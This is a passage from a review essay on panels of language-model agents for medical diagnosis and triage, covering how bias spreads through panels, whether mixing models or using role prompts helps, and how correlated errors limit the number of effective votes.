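| Prediction agent only | 0.205 | 0.054 | 74% |
| All language-model agents | 0.225 | 0.157 | 30% |

When only one agent was biased, the statistical model supplied the answer wherever the two agreed, and an unbiased judge settled the rest. When the judge had the same instruction, it could restore the bias in the disputed cases, which were also the borderline cases where the instruction applied. The safeguard still helped, because nobody had tampered with the statistical model, but it lost more than half of its effect. This comes close to directly demonstrating the argument about outliers, since the safeguard removed most of the bias when one member held it and much less when all the agents did.

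Wu and colleagues go further and state that agents together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their main example is Gemini 3. When only one of its three agents had the instruction, the effect was 0.077, 0.103 or 0.008, depending on the agent. These add up to 0.188, but the effect was 0.366 when all three had the instruction. GPT-5.4 also exceeded the sum, but the other three models fell well short of it. A prediction agent working alone with the instruction had an average effect of 0.246, slightly more than the 0.225 of two biased agents working together, though the two agents had the larger effect when the instruction was to favour boys. Each mathematics test covered only about 79 students, so small differences between these figures mean little.

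### Panels that became slightly less biased

Not all studies of whole panels find that disparities persist at full strength. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 panels of three different models each and had the models in each panel discuss their answers until they agreed. Twelve panels predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer would default on a loan. The researchers compared how well each panel and each of its members performed for men and for women.

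The most basic measure, the gap in accuracy between the sexes, was 3 per cent smaller for the typical panel than for its members on the income data and 8 per cent smaller on the loan data. Most of the other measures also improved slightly. The exception was precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, where the typical gap grew by 6 to 10 per cent.

Individual panels were much less predictable. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points alone and more than 13 together. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points alone and 7.7 or 9.2 together, depending on the form of discussion. In extreme cases the gap grew as much as tenfold, but this is relative to each member's own gap, so a modest change can produce a very large multiple if that gap starts close to zero.

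Unlike the triage experiment, the study did not swap labels. It measured gaps in accuracy, which can arise simply because income is harder to predict for one sex. Still, it shows that testing the members separately is not enough, because members with similar gaps formed one panel that was more biased than any of them and another that was less biased. Madigan and colleagues used different models in every panel to encourage disagreement. They ran no panels of identical models for comparison, so the small typical improvement could come from mixing models or simply from combining three answers.

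## The case that mixing different models is what helps

The third view of specialist panels is that the benefit comes from mixing different models, as Madigan and colleagues did. A panel helps when its members fail on different cases, because the others can then outvote whichever one is wrong. Models from different companies should make more varied errors than one model playing several roles, because they learned from different data and by different methods.

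How much this could matter is easy to calculate. Suppose three agents answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 70 right.

| How the errors fall | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|
| All three agents miss the same 30 questions | 70 |
| No question is missed by more than one agent | 100 |
| Each pair of agents shares 15 errors that the third avoids | 55 |

The members are equally accurate in every row. In the last row no two agents miss the same set of questions, yet the vote does worse than any one of them. So besides being different, a panel's members have to be right where the others are wrong.

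### Three companies' models in one conversation

The most direct medical test comes from Yuan and colleagues, who rebuilt the MAC panel without specialist roles. In one version, the three doctor agents ran on different models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. In the other versions, all three agents ran on the same one of these models. They also tested each model alone. They used three sets of rare-disease cases (MME, HMS and LIRICAL) and 165 complex case reports from the DiagnosisArena benchmark. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis came first.

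| | Cases | Mixed panel | Best single-model panel | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases, combined | 498 | 39.3% | 36.6% | 37.6% |
| MME | 40 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 51.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 35.7% | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| DiagnosisArena | 165 | 36.4% | 35.8% | 32.1% |

The mixed panel beat the best single-model panel in every row, but the margins are small when counted in patients. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed panel was right in 60 cases and the panel of three o4-minis in 59. On MME, it led by two cases. On LIRICAL, by far the largest set, Gemini alone put the right diagnosis first slightly more often than the mixed panel. Across the three rare-disease sets combined, the mixed panel was about five cases ahead of Gemini, fewer than the combined percentages imply. The study reports no significance tests, and a lead of this size could easily be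 chance.

The evidence for mixing is stronger when all ten of a panel's suggestions are counted, not only the first. The mixed panel's list included the correct diagnosis in 61.4 per cent of the rare-disease cases, compared with 57.1 per cent for the best single-model panel and 56.4 per cent for the best model alone, a lead of more than 20 patients over either. Mixing seems to help a panel list the right disease more than it helps the panel rank that disease first.

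The choice of chair complicates the comparison. Because o4-mini chaired every panel in the main experiment, the "single-model" panels of Gemini and Claude agents contained two models. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini alone was right in 33 cases and Claude alone in 32. With o4-mini as chair, three Gemini agents were right in 56 cases and three Claude agents in 54. Much of that improvement probably came from the chair, since o4-mini alone was right in 53.

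Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by changing which model acted as chair on the 40 MME cases. When the chair ran on the same model as the doctors, the panels put the right diagnosis first in 6 cases with o4-mini, 13 with Gemini and 11 with Claude. The mixed panel did so in 16 or 17 cases, whichever model was the chair. This is the study's clearest support for mixing, although it comes from the study's smallest set of cases.

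### Cases rescued and cases lost

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sorted the cases into four groups: both systems right, both wrong, only the mixed panel right (a rescue) and only the comparison system right (a loss). A system counted as right if the correct diagnosis was anywhere on its list, which had ten places for rare diseases and five for DiagnosisArena.

Compared with the best single model, the mixed panel rescued more cases than it lost on all four sets. On MME, Yuan and colleagues report that it rescued nine cases and lost none. Those counts imply that the comparison model was right in 17 cases, which was Claude's score. Gemini, the strongest model, was right in 19, so the panel's net gain over it was seven. On the other sets, the panel lost between 7 and 14 per cent of cases. Against the panel of three o4-minis on HMS, the mixed panel rescued as many cases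 as it lost.

The gains were largest where the models solved different cases. On MME, the published overlap figures imply that the o4-mini panel listed the right diagnosis in 14 cases and the Gemini panel in 19, with only 7 in common. The Claude panel listed it in 23 cases, including 18 of Gemini's 19, so models from different companies can still solve mostly the same cases. The figures also imply that at least one of the three single-model panels found the right diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 cases. The mixed panel found it in 26, so its final lists missed some diagnoses that its member models had found in single-model panels.

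Two published transcripts show how a panel finds or misses the right diagnosis. In the first, a patient has a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest, caused by a rare condition called cerebrocostomandibular syndrome. The panel of three o4-minis never listed the syndrome. In the mixed panel, o4-mini missed it too, but Gemini and Claude each ranked it third. The chair then asked the agents to favour diseases in which the chest defect is central, and all three moved the syndrome to first place.

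The agents' reasons are less reassuring. They had been told only of "abnormal thorax morphology". In their first messages they mentioned gaps in the ribs and a crab-like chest as typical features of two candidate diseases. Gemini later treated both as findings in this patient, Claude called them a "game-changing finding", and the chair cited the rib gaps in its conclusion. Models from three companies had accepted evidence that was not in the case. The mistake did no harm here because the right diagnosis already ranked first by then.

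In the second transcript, the patient has stretch marks, abnormal blood fats and damaged kidneys, and the correct diagnosis is a form of kidney scarring. o4-mini ranked it first when working alone, and a panel of three o4-minis ranked it first in every round. In the mixed panel, o4-mini again ranked it first at the start, but Gemini ranked it sixth and Claude left it out. o4-mini dropped it on its next turn, and the panel settled on a disorder of fat storage.

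### Is the conversation necessary?

Yuan and colleagues did not compare their mixed panel with a plain vote of the three models, so their results can't show whether the discussion added anything beyond collecting three different opinions. Researchers had already combined models without discussion. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), for example, describes a test that used a fixed rule to merge several models' lists of diagnoses for 200 real-life cases.

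Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did the same on a much larger scale, with 2,133 cases and five models from different developers, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model listed five diagnoses without seeing the others' lists. A diagnosis then scored

**score(d) = Σⱼ wⱼ / rⱼ(d)**

where rⱼ(d) is its rank on model j's list and wⱼ is a weight based on that model's accuracy in a separate set of cases. A diagnosis that a model did not list got nothing from it.

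The combined list of five contained the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list. Its top diagnosis was right only about as often as the best model's. The mixed MAC panel showed the same pattern, but here the models did not talk to each other, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from pooling their different candidate diagnoses.

### When a mix is worse than its best member

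Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones on seven benchmarks. They argue that agents with the same configuration soon repeat one another, so further copies add little information about the answer. However, their example of mixing three small models compares the mix with the models' average. The mix could beat that average and still do worse than the best of the three, in which case a developer who already knew which model was best would gain nothing from the panel.

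Other comparisons are less favourable to mixing. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model outperformed combining answers from different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models varied in quality. A weaker model makes different errors but also more of them. By contrast, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) favours mixing, and proposes drawing a model at random from a pool each time an agent speaks. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that mixing models did not improve performance in most cases on *M3MAD-Bench*, a benchmark of debate methods that includes medical questions. In their view, different models do not necessarily reason differently.

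### Choosing members by what they add

If neither the strongest models nor the most varied ones make the best panel, developers need a way to balance the two. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, select members one at a time. The first is the most informative model on its own. Each later choice is the model j with the highest value of

**I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S)**

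Here Y is the right answer, Xⱼ is model j's answer, and X_S is the set of answers from the members already chosen. The expression measures how much model j's answer would reduce the remaining uncertainty about Y. An accurate model that always agrees with the existing members scores zero.

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models erred independently, the best panel would simply consist of the most accurate ones. They also calculated what happens when errors are correlated. In their model, every agent has the same accuracy α, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies to err. Even an infinitely large panel with the best possible rule for combining answers then has an error rate of

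**Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among the models they tested on medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 within one company's family and 0.4 to 0.5 between companies. For agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.75 gives a minimum error of 16.6 per cent, and a correlation of 0.45 gives 10.5 per cent. Mixing companies therefore lowers the floor by more than a third but does not remove it.

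The practical gains were much smaller. The researchers turned 4,183 medical exam questions into yes-or-no questions and chose panels from 12 models. The five most accurate models together were wrong 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for five models chosen for the information they added. In one test run, the panel chosen this way consisted of two OpenAI models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best of them, GPT-5-chat, was wrong 16.9 per cent of the time on its own in that run, so adding the other four models reduced the error rate by roughly half a percentage point.

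A third method, which penalised any similarity between members' answers, did worse. It chose two of the weakest models, each about 66 per cent accurate, as the panel's second and third members, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3 per cent. On general-knowledge questions, the information method again made slightly fewer errors than picking the most accurate models (14.1 against 14.9 per cent for panels of six). On film reviews, where the models' errors were very highly correlated, the gains were modest.

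This method needs many cases with known answers. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, published one that needs none. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how differently two models appear to produce text, using a compression program. If two answers are built in the same way, the program can store both in little more space than one. For answers x and y with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the distance is

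**(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)]**

If two answers take 1,000 bytes each and 1,100 together, the distance between them is 0.1. If they take 1,900 together, it is 0.9. The researchers then removed the part of the distance they could predict from the same answers with their bytes shuffled, so that length and letter frequency would not count.

They scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models, took the 200 most diverse, and compared them with panels whose members were about equally accurate. A panel gave an answer only if at least three of its five models agreed on it. The table shows the results per 100 questions, first as an average over ten benchmarks and then for two of them, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions).

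| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, diverse panels | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Ten benchmarks, comparison panels | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, diverse | 79.2 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, comparison | 76.6 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, diverse | 11.2 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, comparison | 12.4 | 47.0 | 40.6 |

The diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, with fewer on every benchmark, and more correct answers on nine of the ten. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answers fell the most but correct answers fell too, because the members agreed less often and the panels left more questions unanswered. In medicine, that could be a good exchange if a doctor then took over the unanswered cases.

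Choosing panels whose answers differed in meaning removed only 0.3 to 0.5 wrong answers per 100, compared with 1.3 for the compression measure. Models can apparently give answers that look different and still make the same mistakes. The vote again did worse than the best member, which was right on 84.7 questions per 100. Unanswered questions don't fully explain that gap, because the diverse panels were right on only 78.1 even when the most common answer could win without a majority. None of the ten benchmarks tests diagnosis, and the agents did not talk to one another.

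### Adding people to the panel

Human doctors differ from language models more than language models differ from each other. Zöller and colleagues combined their five models with physicians who had diagnosed the same cases on an online platform. Adding a single physician improved every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

This is because the models and physicians made different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55 to 65 per cent of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, especially when both parties were wrong. A panel of models from five developers was therefore less varied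 than a panel of one model and one doctor. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have left out very common and very rare problems, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

These physicians never saw the models' answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested whether that independence matters. In their procedure, a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI system, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ, which happened in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

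Berger and colleagues compared independent voting with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used more than 41,000 existing human decisions on ten tasks, including diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. Independent voting was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who initially disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person sided with the correct AI 71 per cent of the time.

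When the AI was wrong, independent voting was instead about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who had the right answer kept it against wrong advice in 80 per cent of cases, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent. The cases that misled the AI often misled that person too. Voting was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Advice has its own risk, since in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) some physicians gave up a correct diagnosis after a wrong suggestion.

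People also share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, individuals working without AI were 67.8 per cent accurate, and simulated committees of them reached 70.5 per cent by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6 per cent. Participants who had AI help while diagnosing made more varied errors, even though they all used the same AI, and their committees gained more from voting.

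### What mixing does to demographic disparities is unknown

None of these studies measured whether mixing models reduces demographic disparity. Yuan and colleagues, Turkmen and colleagues, and Tieman and Markou counted right and wrong answers, and accuracy can improve while a disparity stays the same. Zöller and colleagues say they did not design their study to address fairness, and they leave open whether combining people and models would reduce or amplify the biases they share.

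The benefits may not carry over. All five models in Wang and colleagues' triage experiment favoured the Black version of a patient, and averaging gaps in the same direction gives a gap between the smallest and the largest. Their one mixed panel did end with a smaller gap, but three runs on 120 cases are weak evidence.

Choosing models that make different errors would not necessarily reduce bias. Two models can miss different diagnoses and still both rate a patient as more urgent when the record gives one race instead of another. A proper test would change only the recorded race and compare how mixed and single-model panels rate the same cases, with the same number of agents and rule for combining their answers.

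## Do role prompts produce different judgements?

Most specialist panels run one model under several role prompts and rely on the roles to make its answers differ. The view that specialists correct one another's biases depends on those differences. If a role changes only the vocabulary of an answer, consulting five specialists is equivalent to asking the same model five times, and a vote among them won't remove the model's consistent errors.

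### Three ways to make a specialist

An agent can become a specialist through a role name, added knowledge, or a separate share of the evidence or tools. The invented prompts below apply each method to the earlier case of the breathless woman with a swollen calf.

| What the agent gets | Example of a prompt | What could change in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A role name | "You are a cardiologist. How urgently does this patient need to be seen?" | Its wording, the diseases it considers first, and how readily it raises the alarm |
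| Added knowledge | "You are a lung specialist. In the Wells score, signs of a clot in the leg add three points towards a clot in the lung." | Any conclusion that was wrong because the model lacked or overlooked this fact |
| A share of the evidence | "You are a radiologist. Read only the X-ray report and list what it supports." | Anything that depends on details the agent does not see, including the nurse's note |

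Added knowledge can correct a mistake only if missing knowledge caused it. In the AMSC experiment, a trained panel beat the plain model even with profiles of irrelevant diseases. Giving agents separate evidence reduces anchoring most directly, because an agent that never reads the word "anxious" cannot give it too much weight. That agent also has no information about the swollen calf, so another part of the panel has to combine the findings.

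Even a role that does change an agent's judgement may not reduce the panel's bias. Suppose that role i shifts the agent's urgency rating by rᵢ points, and let r̄ be the average shift. The earlier formula for the average of n ratings becomes

**expected squared error = (b + r̄)² + s²/n**

Suppose a model rates patients 2 points too low. If four roles shift its ratings by +3, −3, +1 and −1, the agents disagree, but the shifts cancel and the panel's average is still 2 points too low. If all four roles shift the ratings up by 2, the bias disappears, but the same roles would make an unbiased model rate patients 2 points too high. Roles help reliably only if they improve the answer on cases that the model gets wrong without a role prompt, and the aggregation rule gives those answers enough weight.

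### Three cancer specialists on GPT-5

*Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of role names. The researchers gave GPT-5 the records of 100 patients with cancers of the digestive system. A real tumour board, which is a meeting of doctors from several cancer specialties, had already chosen a treatment for each patient. GPT-5 answered every case separately as a surgical oncologist, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist. The researchers sorted the answers into nine kinds of treatment and took a majority vote.

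The surgical and medical oncologists each matched the real board in 84 cases, the radiation oncologist in 78, and their vote in 87. When GPT-5 acted as the whole board in one prompt, it matched in 83. Between 94 and 99 per cent of the specialists' answers used the vocabulary or concerns of their assigned specialty, but this was not significantly related to whether they chose the board's treatment. All three specialists chose the same kind of treatment in 72 cases.

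The published counts also imply how the errors overlapped. All three specialists matched the board in 70 cases, two did in 17, one did in 2, and none did in 11. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed in fewer than one case out of 100, and the vote would have matched the board in about 92. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since some cases are hard for anyone and the board sometimes chose among several reasonable treatments. But no rule that selects one of the three answers could have matched the board in more than 89 cases.

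The specialists often went beyond their own fields. The surgeon recommended treatments that belong to other specialties in 61 per cent of its answers. Across the three roles, answers that combined the specialist's own field with others matched the board 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for answers that kept to one specialty. Stifini and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write three separate lines of specialist reasoning in one reply, followed by a consensus. The surgeon then recommended treatments from other fields in only 20 per cent of cases, and the three texts became much less alike, but the consensus decision did not improve, matching the board in 82 cases.

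The agents showed faint signs of professional preferences. Among the 20 liver and bile-duct cancers, the medical oncologist agent chose drug treatment for three patients whom the real board had sent for surgery. The surgeon agent did so once, as did the panel when it voted. Three cases are too few to establish a preference, but a vote can remove this kind of individual leaning.

The study has no condition in which GPT-5 answers the same prompt three times, so the specialists' disagreements in 28 cases could come from their roles or from the ordinary randomness of the model's replies. The test is also too small to show that the methods are equally good. By Stifini and colleagues' own calculation, 14 of the 15 pairwise comparisons had at most a 41 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, yet they interpret the lack of significant differences as genuine convergence.

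### Does a role name add expertise?

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on earlier models. According to a summary by Stifini and colleagues, the roles did not consistently improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it.

Role names can still lower accuracy on factual questions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every expert persona scored lower than the model without a persona on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the shortest persona lowered accuracy least. On open-ended tasks, long personas improved results in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but worsened them in coding and mathematics. The paper suggests that a persona may shift the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

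*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help* (2026) covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small and mostly in how the answers were communicated. Roles were most useful in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) looked for differences inside the models, partly by switching off neurons while the models answered medical questions under various roles. It found changes in style but no distinct reasoning pathways for clinical roles.

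The best evidence that role names affect judgements comes from Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They gave Qwen and Gemma models hospital discharge notes and asked them to place the main diagnosis in one of 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. A role from the matching specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points compared with no role, while one from the wrong specialty made little difference.

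This task favours role names because the disease groups closely resemble hospital specialties. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist when the right answer is "circulatory" is almost a hint. The wrong specialty did not mislead the models, so they were not following the role name blindly, but the right one could still settle a doubtful case. Whoever sets up a panel does not know in advance which specialist matches the patient. If one agent in five has the right specialty and the other four answer as they would without a role, a majority vote can easily lose the benefit.

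The advantage also disappeared when the answers were open-ended. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compare answers to questions about muscles, bones and joints, without knowing which prompt produced them. Leaving ties aside, the raters preferred answers written without a role to those from the matching specialist by 41 judgements to 23. They preferred the matching specialist to the wrong specialist by 36 to 24, which is weak evidence that the choice of role matters once the model is given one.

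Role names may have more effect when a question has no single right answer. *More Is Not More* (2026) examined the variety of opinions that models produce when they simulate people. It first measured how much variety comes from chance by comparing random halves of the answers to a prompt without a persona. Adding an occupation then increased variety the most, and further demographic details did not consistently add more. This variety may not carry over to medical panels, because a patient's record restricts a diagnosis much more than a survey question restricts an opinion.

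Variety can also be unhelpful. In *MARS* (2025), several agents review another agent's answer, and in one version some reviewers were conservative and others aggressive. Accuracy improved on only one of the tests, and only marginally. The reviewers already varied by chance, and the aggressive ones often criticised correct answers, which led to unnecessary changes. These personas differed in temperament rather than expertise, so the result is more relevant to agents playing devil's advocate than to agents playing specialists such as cardiologists.

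### Biases that a role introduces

A role name can shift an agent's decisions in one direction. Bai and colleagues cite *Bias Runs Deep*, a 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues, as early evidence that personas change how models reason. More recently, *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on triage, using 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. The models chose whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The prompts differed only in one sentence, which told the model it was an emergency doctor, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant. A fourth version omitted the sentence.

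The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. They also made the models more likely to send patients to emergency care, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. Such a change can look like expertise even if the model knows no more medicine. For example, a role might make a model send 20 more patients in every 100 to emergency care, whatever their condition. Accuracy would then rise by up to 20 points if nearly all the patients needed emergency care, and fall by up to 20 points if hardly any did.

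Developers also cannot assume that a word such as "cautious" will shift judgements in the direction they intend. Abdullahi and colleagues added "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency doctor. In HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, the cautious doctor chose emergency care for 72 per cent of patients and the bold one for 69 per cent, but in MedGemma the cautious doctor chose it less often than the bold one, for 85 per cent of patients compared with 87 per cent.

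These results are compatible with the tumour-board study. Stifini and colleagues mainly compared specialists with one another and had no condition without a role, so they could not detect a shift common to all the roles. Abdullahi and colleagues included such a condition and found that the emergency roles made models more inclined to escalate. A panel of an emergency doctor and an emergency nurse could therefore agree on a decision because both prompts had introduced the same bias, which would make r̄ in the formula nonzero. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test primary-care doctors, cardiologists or other specialists, whose roles might push in different directions. Prompts that prescribe conduct as well as a profession can have larger effects, as Bai and colleagues found with the chair's persona.

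### A named specialist against a real one

A role may change a model's judgement without bringing it closer to a specialist's. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with those of specialists in YouTube recordings of real tumour boards. A model receives a summary of the case, the meeting's slides and a role such as surgeon, then answers a question that the board asked that specialist. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores the answer from 1 to 5 against what the real specialist said.

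On 4,844 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average score of nine open-weight models, at 3.43. A 3 means the answer has the right general direction but loses something important, such as a condition or a reason, while a 4 means it preserves the core meaning. The models did worst when they had to discuss published evidence, suggest a clinical trial or recommend a treatment.

| Type of question | Questions | Average of nine models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek answers with an unsupported claim |
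|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying a clinical detail | 178 | 3.30 | 3.65 | 8.4% |
| Interpreting findings | 1,284 | 3.17 | 3.65 | 10.3% |
| Recommending a treatment | 1,139 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 10.8% |
| Suggesting a clinical trial | 73 | 2.69 | 3.14 | 31.5% |
| Discussing evidence | 677 | 2.69 | 3.23 | 23.5% |

The weakest areas are those where a specialist brings outside knowledge to the meeting, such as the results of a recent trial or experience with similar patients. A role name does not give a model that knowledge. General medical training did not reliably do so either, since three of the four medical models ranked in the bottom three places, although the models also differed in size and design.

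Every model in the benchmark had a role, so the results don't show whether a model without one would have scored the same. Li, Ge and colleagues did not run the leading closed models on these questions, and they have not yet checked the automatic scores against clinicians' judgements. The real specialists' answers also reflect the opinion of one meeting, and another surgeon might reasonably have answered differently.

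One of the recorded meetings shows how a specialist can change a decision. The board considered repeating radiation to the same area in a man with prostate cancer. It dropped the idea after the radiation oncologist identified a previous dose of 71.8 gray, and eventually chose surveillance. The specialist contributed a decisive fact about the patient, which an agent can do only if it has the relevant record and recognises its importance.

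### Agents that read different parts of the record

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for brain tumours in which specialist agents each see only part of the record. One compares scans, another interprets tissue samples, a third checks genetic markers, a fourth searches guidelines and a fifth plans treatment. They write short claims, each linked to its evidence, in a shared ledger. A critic challenges the claims, a safety agent can block a recommendation, and a chair writes the final plan.

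The system's plans had an action F1 score of 0.772 on 360 cases, and the simpler versions scored lower. Action F1 rises when a plan includes the actions that experts considered appropriate and leaves out others.

| Version | Separate specialists | Action F1 | Harmful recommendations | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No | 0.612 | 14.2% | 0.18 |
| One agent with document search | No | 0.659 | 11.3% | 0.27 |
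| One agent that plans and criticises its plan | No | 0.694 | 9.1% | 0.43 |
| Specialists in free discussion | Yes | 0.708 | 8.7% | 0.72 |
| Specialists with a ledger | Yes | 0.741 | 6.8% | 0.78 |
| Full system | Yes | 0.772 | 3.9% | 0.84 |

The closest test of using separate specialists compares specialists in free discussion with a single agent that criticises its own plan. The specialists scored only 0.014 higher. This could understate the benefit of dividing the work, because the single agent also had part of the ledger, which the specialists lacked. The ledger and the safety agent, both added later, were each associated with a gain of about 0.03.

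Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that every version had the same model, evidence, access to document search, temperature and total number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. Their tables cast doubt on this, because the model alone had no document search and the full system cost more than four times as much. They also say they kept the number of samples fixed, but no baseline tests simple repetition by taking a vote over repeated answers from one agent.

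The paper also reports two different scores for what should be the same system, which affects its main result. The version with a ledger supposedly differs from the full system only in lacking the safety agent, and it scores 0.741. Elsewhere, the full system without its safety agent scores 0.776, slightly better than with it. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or name the underlying model. It also does not test a version in which the same specialists all read the full record, so it shows how a panel can divide evidence but not whether dividing it improves the panel's decisions.

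### Separating the role, the knowledge and the evidence

A decisive experiment would give every panel the same model and budget, and switch role names, added knowledge and divided evidence on and off independently, giving eight kinds of panel. The simplest, with no roles, no added knowledge and the full record for every agent, would be a vote over repeated answers. In the panels with divided evidence, the agents would together hold the same record that each agent reads in the other panels. A further control would give agents irrelevant knowledge of the same length, as the AMSC experiment did, to test whether any effect comes from the content or just the longer prompt.

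The researchers would record each agent's answer before any discussion and compare the disagreement between roles with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. If specialists disagree in 28 per cent of cases and repeated runs disagree in 27, the role names have added almost no disagreement. The researchers would also count the cases in which every agent is wrong. If roles increase disagreement without reducing that count, the panel is no more likely to include a right answer. Changing only the nurse's note or the patient's race would show whether each kind of specialist removes a particular bias, keeps it or adds another.

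Such a test needs more cases than the tumour-board study had. In that study, the vote matched the real board in seven cases where GPT-5's single-prompt board did not, and the reverse happened in three. If that pattern is real, a test would need nearly 500 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

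## Do different models make independent errors?

Models from different companies fail on the same cases much more often than they would by chance, and they often give the same wrong answer. As a result, a panel of nine or even 32 different models may provide about as much information as two independent voters. Mixed panels still did slightly better than single-model panels in the medical tests. Single-model panels are more limited because repeated answers from one model share even more errors.

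### From correlated errors to effective votes

Error correlation measures how far two agents tend to be wrong on the same cases. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of cases that both get wrong, the correlation is

**r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose two agents each misdiagnose 30 out of 100 patients. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about 9 patients on average, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0. If they misdiagnose the same 30 patients, r is 1. If they have 17 misdiagnosed patients in common, r is 0.38.

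The effective number of votes turns this correlation into a panel size. Let each of k agents have an error with variance s², and let every pair have the correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is ks² + k(k − 1)rs², so the variance of the average is

**(s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)**

A panel of m independent agents would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

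**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Nine agents with an error correlation of r = 0.391 are worth 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. Five such agents are worth 1.95 votes and 32 are worth 2.44. Adding more agents with the same correlation brings the total closer to 1/r, about 2.6, but never above it.

The formula measures how much scatter a panel removes, but it can miss bias entirely. Correlation depends on how errors vary around their average, so a bias that is the same in every case does not affect it. Nine agents that share such a bias but otherwise err independently still count as nine votes. A shared bias that appears only in some cases, such as those with a misleading nurse's note, does raise the correlation.

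*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities. Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth only as much as 1.65 independent ones. Most of the models also tended to err in the same direction. If their biases had pointed in random directions, averaging across models would have shrunk the bias by a factor of roughly three to four. In two of the four sets of results, averaging did not shrink it at all, and the largest reduction was by a factor of 1.65.

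### Nine models worth two votes

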